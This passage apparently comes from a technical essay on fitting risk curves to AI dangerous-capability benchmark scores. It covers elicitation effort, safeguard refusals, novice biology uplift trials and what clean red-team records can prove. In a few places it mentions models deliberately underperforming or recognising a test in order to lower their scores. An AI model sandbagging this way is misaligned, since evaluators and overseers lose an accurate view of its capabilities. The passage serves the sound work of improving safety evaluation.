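| Score | Risk if tested with low effort | Risk if tested with high effort | Share tested with high effort | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.28 |
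| 40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 90% | 0.23 |

The pooled risk is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28 at a score of 20 and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23 at a score of 40, a drop of 0.05. If the share of high-effort tests had stayed at 10 percent, the risk at 40 would have been 0.47, an increase of 0.19. The rise in that share to 90 percent lowers the risk at 40 by 0.24, which more than offsets the increase.

With equal numbers of systems at the two scores, PAV would merge them and report 0.255 for both, even after a million trials. That is about half the true risk of a system that reached 40 on low effort, and two and a half times that of a system that needed high effort to reach 20. The figure is perfectly calibrated for the whole group, but none of the four kinds of system in it has a risk of 0.255.

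At these levels of risk, the 5 percent rule would require safeguards for every system. But if all the risks were an eighth as large, a system that scored 40 with low elicitation effort would have a risk of 6.3 percent, and PAV would estimate it at 3.2 percent. The developer would then release the system without the safeguards the rule requires.

The imbalance has to be large to reverse the curve. Here, the pooled risk at 40 falls below the 0.28 at 20 only if evaluators tested more than 73 percent of the systems at 40 with high effort. Smaller imbalances flatten the curve and are harder to notice because risk still rises with the score. If half the systems at 40 had a high-effort test, the pooled risk would rise from 0.28 at 20 to 0.35 at 40, and PAV would leave both values unchanged. A system that reached 40 on low effort would still have a risk of 0.50, well above the 0.35 on the curve.

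### Why randomising effort does not help

Among systems with the same score, capability and effort remain connected even if an evaluator chooses the level of effort at random. Random choice makes strong and weak systems equally likely to get a thorough test, which removes the connection only across the systems as a whole.

Suppose half the systems have a capability of 20 and a risk of 0.1, and the other half have a capability of 30 and a risk of 0.4. Capability here is the score a system would get with low effort. The evaluator tosses a coin to choose low or high effort for each system, and high effort adds 20 points to the score.

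| Score | Capability | Points from effort | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.4 |

A system that scores 40 must be a weak one that received extra elicitation effort, so it is less dangerous than a system that scores 30. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) would assign both scores a risk of 0.25, which is too low for 30 and too high for 40.

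Raising a threshold can also lower the average risk of the systems above it. Systems that score 30 or more have an average risk of 0.3, but those that score 40 or more have an average risk of 0.25. This could not happen under a strict monotone likelihood ratio between score and capability. Milgrom proves that, under this condition, a result in a higher range of scores is always stronger evidence of a high hidden value. He also gives an earlier example similar to the coin toss, in which a firm's profit is the sum of an agent's effort, from 0 to 0.9, and a random 0 or 1. A profit of 1.0 means that the agent did nothing, even though a profit of 0.9 means that the agent worked as hard as possible.

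Whether random effort does any damage depends on how the extra points are distributed. A theorem that Efron proved in 1965 covers the case in which the score is the sum of two independent parts and both have *log-concave* distributions, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. The normal distribution is one example. For whole-number values, *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) gives the condition as

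P(*x*)² ≥ P(*x* − 1) × P(*x* + 1)

for every *x*. Counted in steps of 10 points, the coin toss adds either 0 or 2 steps, each with probability 1/2, and never 1 step. At *x* = 1 the left side is therefore 0 and the right side is 1/4, so the condition fails.

Risk would rise steadily with the score if the evaluator used three levels of effort that added 0, 10 and 20 points with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A score of 30 could then come from a strong system with no extra points or from a weak one with 10. Averaging over the possibilities gives risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at scores of 20, 30, 40 and 50. Saumard and Wellner's proof shows that when the outcome depends on capability alone, only the distribution of the points from effort needs to be log-concave. The evaluator would therefore not need to know the distribution of capability, which nobody knows.

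Filling the gap between the two levels is not always enough, even if small additions are more common than large ones. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, builds on work by Chambers and Healy to give a counterexample that can be restated in terms of scores. Let capability lie between 0 and 20, and let effort add between 0 and 40 points. The density of the added points falls steadily to a third of its starting height at 20 points, then stays level up to 40. A system that scores 40 gained at least 20 points from effort, and all gains in that range are equally likely, so its score gives no information about its capability. A system that scores 20 gained at most 20 points, and smaller gains are more likely in that range, so it is probably one of the more capable systems. If capabilities are spread evenly, the average capability is 11.7 for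 systems that score 20 and 10 for those that score 40.

There is no strong reason to expect real elicitation effort to meet the log-concavity condition. Evaluators tend to use a few standard settings with gaps between them. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, used token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual defaults for their benchmarks. Pooling their scores with published ones could easily recreate the coin toss.

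If evaluators don't assign effort at random, another danger is that it may correlate negatively with capability. This could happen if they kept working on systems that scored badly and stopped early on those that scored well. Saumard and Wellner work out the case of two correlated normal quantities. If capability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the contribution of effort has one of 20, a correlation below −0.5 makes average capability fall as the score rises. Randomising effort prevents this. It also lets evaluators estimate a separate curve for each level of effort without bias, if they record the effort and include it in the fit.

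### When the trial uses the same effort as the score

The strongest objection is that the examples treat effort as if it affected only the score. If the red team runs each trial with the same effort that produced the system's score, a system with a large token budget on the benchmark also has a large budget in the trial. Effort then raises both its score and its chance of success, so a high score due largely to effort would still indicate a high risk that the system succeeds in the trial.

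In the best case for this argument, effort helps exactly as much in the trial as on the benchmark. Two systems with the same score then have the same chance of success, however they reached that score, so *a*(*s*) equals *b*(*s*) and the last term of the slope disappears. Risk then never falls as the score rises, whatever the mix of effort levels. Efron's theorem also covers some cases where effort doesn't help equally in both. If capability and the points from effort are independent and both log-concave, any quantity that never falls as either of them rises has an average that never falls as their sum rises.

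The argument still holds only if effort helps enough in the trial. In the coin-toss example, the weak system has a 10 percent chance of success with low effort, and the strong one has a 40 percent chance. If high effort raised these chances to 30 and 70 percent, the risks at the four scores would be 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, and the curve would still dip in the middle. To remove the dip, high effort would have to raise the weak system's chance to at least 40 percent. Effort could easily help less in a trial than on a benchmark, for example if the dangerous task needs knowledge that the model lacks and can't work out.

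The reply can't be used for the twelve invented systems, because evaluators used two different budgets for the scores but ran every trial under one protocol. In a new study, a red team could match the effort in the trials to the effort behind the scores, and the curve would then estimate the probability that a trial succeeds with that matched effort. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues more generally that a rate of harmful results depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol as well as the model, so changing any of those four can change the rate for the same model.

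Matching the trials therefore restores monotonicity for trial success, but not for capability. Suppose two systems both scored 40, one with low effort and the other with high effort that added 20 points. Under matched trials, they might succeed equally often and get the same risk estimate. But a realistic attacker who obtains both can use high effort on both, however much effort the evaluator used. If high effort again adds 20 points, the first system will perform at the level of 60 while the second stays at 40. The risk at a given score is then higher for a system that reached it with less effort, as in the worked reversal.

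Estimates of harm have this problem too, and safeguards add another. Developers add safeguards to models that cross a capability threshold, so models just above it may cause less harm than those just below. Harm could then fall as the score rises, even if every evaluator put in the same effort and every score measured capability perfectly.

### Whose effort should set the standard?

To estimate capability, evaluators need to test all systems with comparable effort, and that effort should resemble an attacker's. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines the goal of elicitation as finding the score a model would reach with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make.

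Shah and colleagues concede that this standard has no clear boundary, because there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. They also warn that once a model is in wide use, someone may discover a new technique that shows its safeguards were insufficient. They cite a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to a factor of twenty. To be safe, evaluators could put in more effort, weighted by its quality, than any likely attacker, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources for safety. They leave open how much effort is right.

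Their objection to excessive effort matters less when fitting a calibration curve. If evaluators and red teams both test every system with more effort than attackers would use, the curve will overstate the risk, but the systems will be compared on equal terms. When effort is uneven, the direction of the error is unpredictable. In the worked reversal, uneven effort made one estimate too low and another too high.

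"A motivated bad actor" also covers people with very different means. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators match their effort to the technical sophistication of a specified kind of attacker, and that they register this choice in advance. To imitate an attacker with some expertise, evaluators can give the model hints about steps the attacker could do without its help, so that it doesn't fail on them. To imitate an organisation, they can run many sessions and divide the work among several people. The paper also warns that evaluations on very small budgets may systematically underestimate what well-funded attackers can do.

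Developers have begun to adopt the principle but don't give figures. The policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for instance, lists fine-tuning as a technique but doesn't specify how much computing power goes into it. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether two scores from the same company reflect equal elicitation effort, let alone two scores from different companies.

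Different attackers call for different curves. McFadyen and colleagues note that high-budget results are informative about well-resourced actors, and low-budget results about how accessible a capability is to people with fewer resources. To compare generations of models, they recommend testing at matched budgets across a wide range. Following this advice, an evaluator could fit one curve for a lone criminal and another for a state-backed group, each using scores and trials at the corresponding level of effort. But each curve would need its own trials, and a dozen trials are too few even for one curve.

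Testing every system on the same low budget is cheaper, but it assumes that extra effort helps all of them about equally. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often reach higher performance only at larger budgets. Suppose an older system scores 30 on a low budget and 35 on a high one, while a newer system scores 25 and 60. A low-budget test ranks the older system first, which may be right for an attacker with little money. But the newer system is more dangerous in the hands of a well-funded attacker, so risk falls as the low-budget score rises, even though both systems had the same budget. A system may also underperform deliberately, in which case its score understates its capability even when the evaluator's effort matches the attacker's.

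## What experiments show about effort, scores and real outcomes

How much uneven effort matters depends on how strongly effort affects scores, and whether risk rises with the score depends on how closely scores follow real outcomes. Researchers have studied these two relationships separately. They test the effect of effort by giving the same models larger budgets and measuring how their scores change. The relationship between scores and real outcomes is harder to study because it requires simulated attacks or human participants as well as models.

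### What a larger budget adds

The June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute covers seven benchmarks and twelve models, though only two models attempted all seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted five benchmarks, with ten runs per model on each task. The model learned whether each answer was correct in five of those runs and received only an acknowledgement in the other five. The software around the models was deliberately simple. It allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, summarised earlier work when the record grew too long, and accepted up to 999 answers.

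The table compares the score at the largest budget with the score at the budget evaluators typically use. Where published budgets vary, the comparison uses the highest one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
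| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two smallest gains, on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, have different explanations. Evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, so the experiment less than doubled the budget. On HealthBench, it multiplied the budget by more than 600, but the scores barely moved. An evaluator could therefore compare HealthBench scores from very different budgets without much error, but not scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

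Models also differ widely around these averages. McFadyen and colleagues report a FrontierMath gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points, so the spread is almost as large as the gain. Evaluators therefore can't correct old scores for a larger budget by adding the same number of points to each one.

Token budget mattered most clearly on the cybersecurity tests, which are also the closest of the seven to dangerous capability. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. A model counted as improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a lenient criterion. In the simulated network attack, three of the five models were still improving at up to 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) probably because it lacked the ability to get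 further, and the newest (Claude Mythos Preview) after completing most of the attack.

Effort thus seems to add little to the score of a model that is far too weak for a task or has nearly mastered it, and most to the scores of models in between. This makes it harder to work out what a score would have been at another budget than in the coin-toss example, which assumed that high effort adds 20 points to every system's score.

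Tokens are also only part of elicitation effort, so two evaluators could report the same token budget and still differ substantially in effort. HealthBench scores barely changed with a larger budget but depended strongly on how models used it. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs totaling the same 10 million tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 50 to 78 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 9 points without feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. An attacker who can run code and see whether it works gets that kind of feedback.

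### Where extra budget bought little

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that doubling the token limit made almost no difference. Government institutes tested two openly available models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a much easier set of 79 capture-the-flag tasks. The models made ten attempts at each task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the institutes repeated some tests with 5 million. The researchers also simulated lower limits by counting only the successes that came within them. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

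Raising the token limit hardly improved Model E's success rate, even though the model ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts. In 55 percent of all its attempts, Model E produced nearly identical consecutive reasoning steps, so the extra tokens mostly went to more repetition. Model F did this in only 4 percent of attempts and tended to give up early instead. Both models succeeded in only about one in ten Cybench attempts.

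Stronger models can make use of a larger budget on the same benchmark. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models three attempts at each of 39 Cybench tasks, with a cap of $2.10 per attempt for most of them. They also recalculated the results as if the cap had been $0.80. The higher cap raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 55.6 to 74.4 percent and that of DeepSeek v4 Flash from 76.1 to 86.3 percent. GPT-5.5 rose only from 91.5 to 94.0 percent, because it solved most tasks cheaply.

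The difference between the two studies fits a pattern that McFadyen and colleagues found on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving. Giving every model a low budget would therefore tend to narrow the gap in scores between strong and weak models.

Kassianik and colleagues also ran a defensive test, BOTS v1, in which a model searches the security logs of a fictional company to answer 31 questions about two intrusions. Models that spent more did not necessarily do better. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 percent of the points for $28.80 in total, while DeepSeek v4 Pro spent $71.82 and earned 77.8 percent. Doubling the spending cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0 to 73.9 percent, well within the margin of error. Models often spent the extra money on further searches after they had already missed the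 crucial evidence. A higher cap did help GPT-5.5, which gained 6.9 points when its cap rose above $0.80, more than it gained on Cybench.

### Do models change places?

A calibration curve can correct for a change in the general level of scores, but not for a wrong ranking. McFadyen and colleagues' correlations imply that some models changed rank as the budget grew, although they do not tabulate the ranking at each budget.

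McFadyen and colleagues measure correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six models form 15 pairs. On TerminalBench, τ between release date and success at the largest budget was 0.867, so the newer model did better in 14 pairs and the older one in one. They also recorded the budget at which each model first solved more than 5 percent of tasks. The correlation of that budget with release date was −0.467, so the newer model passed 5 percent at a smaller budget in 11 pairs and the older one in four. In each of those four pairs the older model was ahead at some small budget, but it was still ahead at the largest budget in at most one. The order therefore reversed in at least three pairs as the budget grew.

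The same arithmetic gives at least four swaps among the 15 pairs on FrontierMath, at least two on Humanity's Last Exam, and at least a dozen among the 45 pairs on the capture-the-flag tasks. These swaps occurred at budgets so small that one of the two models solved at most one task in twenty. Some may be due to chance, especially on FrontierMath, where the experiment used only 12 tasks. The correlations do not show how many models change places at the budgets evaluators normally use.

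The joint testing exercise seems to show a reversal at a more realistic success rate. Model F solved more than half of the Intercode tasks with just 125,000 tokens, and its success rate climbed faster than Model E's. With the full budget, Model E solved roughly 67 percent of the tasks and Model F roughly 57 percent, so a test with a small budget would apparently have ranked Model F higher.

Testing models with unequal budgets can reverse their ranking. On Cybench with a cap of $2.10, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4 percent of tasks and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 79.5 percent. With a cap of $0.80, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1 percent, so an evaluator who compared that result with Luna's at $2.10 would rank Luna first.

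### Scores that measure refusals

Safeguards changed some scores much more than any budget did. When Kassianik and colleagues first tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench, it refused in 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4 percent. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified their account, it scored 87.2 percent. They do not attribute the whole change to verification, because the runs took place on different dates and OpenAI's systems had also changed. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools and scored zero.

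A low score caused by refusals may help predict harm by ordinary users, provided the safeguards hold, but it is badly misleading for predicting capability. A zero puts Claude Fable 5 at the bottom of the range, so isotonic regression would give it the lowest estimate of any model. If it later succeeded in a red-team trial without its safeguards, PAV would pool that success with the failures of much weaker models and raise the estimate for all of them.

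### How often evaluators state their settings

Evaluators usually can't adjust for uneven effort because they don't know how much effort went into each published score. *Frontier Lag* checked the full text of academic papers for the settings that applied to the model under test, such as reasoning mode, tools and prompting. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2 percent) reported all of them. Among papers from 2026, the share was 3 percent. While 72 percent of papers described their prompting strategy, only 5.6 percent of those on models able to use tools stated whether the model had any.

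The audit covers papers in fields such as medicine, law and education, and developers may document their dangerous-capability tests better. A smaller survey by McFadyen and colleagues is more relevant to those tests because it includes developers' system cards as well as leaderboards and papers. They checked 61 sources that reported results on their seven benchmarks or described how to run them. The token budget was missing from 69 percent of these sources, the number of runs per task from 56 percent, and the number of answers a model could submit from 46 percent. An evaluator who assembled the twelve-system table from such sources would have no token budget for about eight systems.

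### A trial fit with a second test as the outcome

The results from Kassianik and colleagues let us try isotonic calibration on real models, with BOTS v1, a security test, standing in for the outcome. Sixteen models have scores on both Cybench and BOTS v1. If the Cybench score is a good guide to skill in security work, the average BOTS result should rise with it. Each BOTS result is the share of points earned, so it lies between 0 and 100 percent, and PAV works on it as it does on success rates.

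The last two columns give the isotonic fit with and without three models whose Cybench runs differed from the rest. Claude Fable 5 refused every task, and GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek v4 Pro had spending caps of $0.80 and $0.75 instead of $2.10. For the GPT-5.6 models, the table uses the later runs.

| Model | Cybench (%) | BOTS v1 (%) | Fit to all 16 (%) | Fit to 13 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (refused) | 0.0 | 88.4 | 61 | – |
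| GLM 4.7 Flash | 25.6 | 38.4 | 61 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (low cap) | 29.1 | 75.2 | 61 | – |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35.9 | 41.6 | 61 | 42 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 40.2 | 62.1 | 62 | 62 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro (low cap) | 43.9 | 77.8 | 73 | – |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 71.8 | 73.0 | 73 | 71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.6 | 71.2 | 73 | 71 |
| GLM 5.2 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 73 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2 | 93.9 | 80 | 80 |
| MiniMax M3 | 76.5 | 67.2 | 80 | 80 |
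| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5 | 77.9 | 80 | 80 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 80 | 80 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4 | 73.0 | 80 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2 | 78.8 | 80 | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1 | 81.0 | 81 | 81 |

For the thirteen models that Kassianik and colleagues tested under similar conditions, the curve rises from 38 to 81 percent. Adding the other three raises the bottom of the curve to 61 percent and removes more than half of the rise. All three did better on BOTS v1 than models with similar Cybench scores, as one would expect if refusals and small budgets had lowered their Cybench scores. The mixed curve still rises, so an evaluator could not tell from its shape that the low end is wrong by about 20 points.

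The small budget probably explains only part of GPT-5.4 Mini's position. The largest gain that Kassianik and colleagues measured from lifting the $0.80 cap was 19 points. A gain that large would raise GPT-5.4 Mini's Cybench score to 48, and its BOTS result of 75 percent would still be somewhat high for that score. BOTS v1 is also an old public test, and three models could earn about half of the points without access to the logs, so some results may reflect memory more than skill. The curve also describes only averages. Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 had almost the same Cybench score but were 27 points apart on BOTS v1.

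A defensive test is a weak substitute for a real attack. The simulated network attack used by McFadyen and colleagues is a better one. Five models attempted both this attack and the capture-the-flag tasks. In almost every pair of models, the newer one scored higher on the capture-the-flag tasks. In the network attack, the oldest model made little progress and the newest completed most of the steps. With similar effort for every model, success in the attack therefore seems to have risen with the benchmark score, at least between the two ends of the range. But the evidence comes from five models, two companies and one simulated network.

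### Novices in a laboratory

For biological risk, the outcome usually involves a person doing physical work with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

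Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three.

Other outcomes from the same trial look more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial,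 and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Whether an isotonic curve through these results would rise therefore depends on the outcome chosen. If we treat the internet group as people using a system with the lowest possible score, the success rate for the core tasks falls from 6.6 to 5.2 percent as the score goes up. PAV would pool the groups at 9 out of 153, or 5.9 percent, and return a flat line. For cell culture, it would return a step from 55 to 69 percent.

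Neither result properly tests monotonicity, because the trial has only one point on the score axis besides the absence of AI. Everyone in the AI group could use the same set of models and switch between them, so the trial can't show whether a model scoring 80 helps more than a model scoring 60. The fall on the core tasks is a difference of one successful person, which could easily be chance, so it is no evidence that better AI lowers the risk. The rise in cell culture weakly supports the claim that some AI helps more than none.

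A trial that compared two models would have to be much larger. If participants succeeded 6 percent of the time with one model and 12 percent with a better one, researchers would need about 360 participants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Easier tasks or finer measures of progress would reduce the number needed, but the trial would then measure something less like the actual harm.

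Comparing participants by how much they used the models does not solve this problem. Hong and colleagues checked whether people who exchanged more tokens with the models per session did better, but only for cell culture, because too few people had completed the later tasks. They found no clear relationship. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a moderate harm or a large benefit. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were stuck may have asked more questions. Random assignment protects the main result from this kind of bias, but not this comparison.

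The records also suggest why high benchmark scores did not lead to more success. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for the cloning task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, participants with access to AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

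### Similar models, a different outcome

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same period, found a much larger effect. It tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long coding task each, with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they did significantly better on nearly all of the tasks. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results.

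The lower end of this interval, 2.63, is just above the upper end of the interval from the laboratory trial, 2.62. The two ratios measure slightly different things, since one compares accuracy on questions and the other compares completion of laboratory tasks. But the models were of the same generation. Zhang and colleagues provided o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, among others, and the laboratory trial used the models that the same three companies offered that summer. At roughly the same capability score, the estimated benefit ranges from perhaps none to more than fourfold, depending on the outcome measured. A curve fitted to accuracy on questions would greatly overstate how much such models helped novices with laboratory work.

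The computer study is also closer to a benchmark than to a red-team trial, because its outcome is whether a person answers a benchmark question correctly. It therefore connects a model's score to the score of a person using the model, and even that connection is loose. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, because the novices did not get the models' best answers. The user's effort and skill thus affect the outcome much as an evaluator's effort affects the score. As users gain experience, the outcome at a given score could rise without any change in the model.

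This study cannot trace a curve over scores either, because participants could combine several models, as a real attacker might, and nobody assigned them to stronger or weaker ones. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11 percent of participants used it, and its arrival had no significant effect on the results. Zhang and colleagues mention that Anthropic had run its own trials with novices on two successive models, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Repeating a trial on successive models could fill in a curve, but they note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, too few to distinguish one model from the next.

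All these results concern models much weaker than the current ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites both the laboratory trial and the computer study, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed, and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Anthropic's exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 involved a far stronger model but produced written research proposals, so it does not show whether the gap between digital and laboratory work has narrowed.

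## What a record without successes can rule out

A few novices in the laboratory trial completed all the core tasks, but in tests for catastrophic risk, often no trial succeeds. PAV then returns 0 at every score, whether there were 12 trials or 12,000, because neighbours with equal outcomes are never in the wrong order. Under the 5 percent rule, the developer would release every system without safeguards.

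Such a *clean record* rules out much less than the curve suggests. By the binomial formula used earlier for three failures, 20 clean trials on one system still allow a risk of up to 13.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. Excluding a risk of 1 percent takes 299 clean trials. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, found no false positives in a check of 20 components. The researchers had set a tolerance of 20 percent in advance, so they counted the result as confirmation of safety. The same record would not have been enough for a tolerance of 5 percent.

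Evaluators who assume that risk never falls as the score rises should run their trials on the highest-scoring system, because the upper limit on its risk then also applies to every lower-scoring system. If they instead test 20 systems with different scores once each and every trial fails, Morris's method gives an upper limit of 14 percent for the lowest-scoring system but 95 percent for the highest.

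The alternatives to isotonic regression don't solve the problem. Platt scaling returns a flat line at 1/(*n* + 2), which comes entirely from its adjusted target for failures. After 18 clean trials the line is at 5 percent, low enough for the developer to release every system, although the binomial limit is still 15 percent. If a new system scores above all earlier ones, Venn-Abers prediction gives it the pair of probabilities 0 and 1, however many clean trials there have been.

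### How far a clean record shifts the odds

An upper limit shows which success rates a record excludes. To see how much the record should change someone's mind, we can compare two rival rates. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a trial succeeds if the system is dangerous, and *q*₀ the chance if it is acceptably safe. If the trials are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *q*₁)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − *q*₀)ⁿ in the second. The likelihood ratio of the clean record is therefore

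Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test that the system is dangerous equal the odds before the test multiplied by Λ. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates the likelihood ratio for a clean record on 520 prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench. If a dangerous system produces harmful output 0.1 percent of the time and a safe one 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the dangerous rate a probability of 44 percent after a clean record. The closeness of the two rates is only part of the reason, because the ratio would be 0.999⁵²⁰, or 0.59, even if the safe system never produced harmful output. If the rates were ten times higher, at 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 458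 clean prompts would cut the odds of the dangerous rate to a tenth of what they were before the test.

Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed for a given ratio:

*n* = ln Λ / ln[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)] ≈ −ln Λ / (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

The approximation holds when both rates are small. If both rates are ten times lower, the test needs about ten times as many trials.

| Success rate of a dangerous system | Clean trials to exclude that rate (95% confidence) | Clean trials to cut the odds to a tenth, against half that rate |
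|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

Evaluators can run that many trials when a computer sends and scores the prompts, but they can hardly do so when each trial takes a red team several days.

The size of the shift the developer needs depends on the losses and on the odds before the test. Under the 5 percent rule, the odds of danger must fall to 1 in 19 or lower before the developer can leave the safeguards out. When comparing 1 percent with 0.5 percent, someone who starts from even odds needs 585 clean trials, while someone who starts with a 20 percent probability of danger needs 310. Two people who agree about a record of 400 clean trials can therefore still disagree about the release.

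Even a record with one success can be evidence of safety when we are comparing two possible success rates. In 520 trials, a system with a rate of 1 percent should produce about five successes, and a system with half that rate should produce two or three. A single success therefore cuts the odds of the higher rate, relative to the lower one, by a factor of nearly seven. It also proves, if verified, that the system can do the task at all, whereas a record without successes can never prove that it can't.

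### When a failure is informative

The same formula works for trials much larger than a single prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. If such an attack succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failed attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If each prompt were instead a separate trial, with a success rate of 0.1 percent against dangerous systems and 0.05 percent against safe ones, it would take about 4,400 failed prompts to provide as much evidence.

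If the attack also succeeds against 85 percent of safe systems, one failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Five independent failures have a combined ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first attack. If the attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of system, its failures provide no evidence. An attack might succeed against safe systems because the stand-in task is too easy, or because graders accept instructions that sound plausible but would not work.

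When no trial has succeeded, the strength of the evidence for safety depends more on the difference between the trial's success rates against dangerous and safe systems than on their ratio. Suppose a trial succeeds against 10 percent of dangerous systems and 0.1 percent of safe ones. A success would multiply the odds that a system is dangerous by 100, but a failure would lower them by only about 10 percent, so it would take 23 failures to cut the odds to a tenth. A short record without successes is strong evidence of safety only if the trial usually succeeds against dangerous systems.

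Evaluators can measure *q*₁ with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. The control also needs a fair number of trials, because nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 61 percent. With *q*₀ at 10 percent, the ratio for one failure could then be 0.44 instead of 0.11. The control can also overestimate *q*₁ if the system under test recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. If the red team uses less effort than the attackers in question would, *q*₁ will be lower than the rate those attackers could achieve.

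### Trials that fail together

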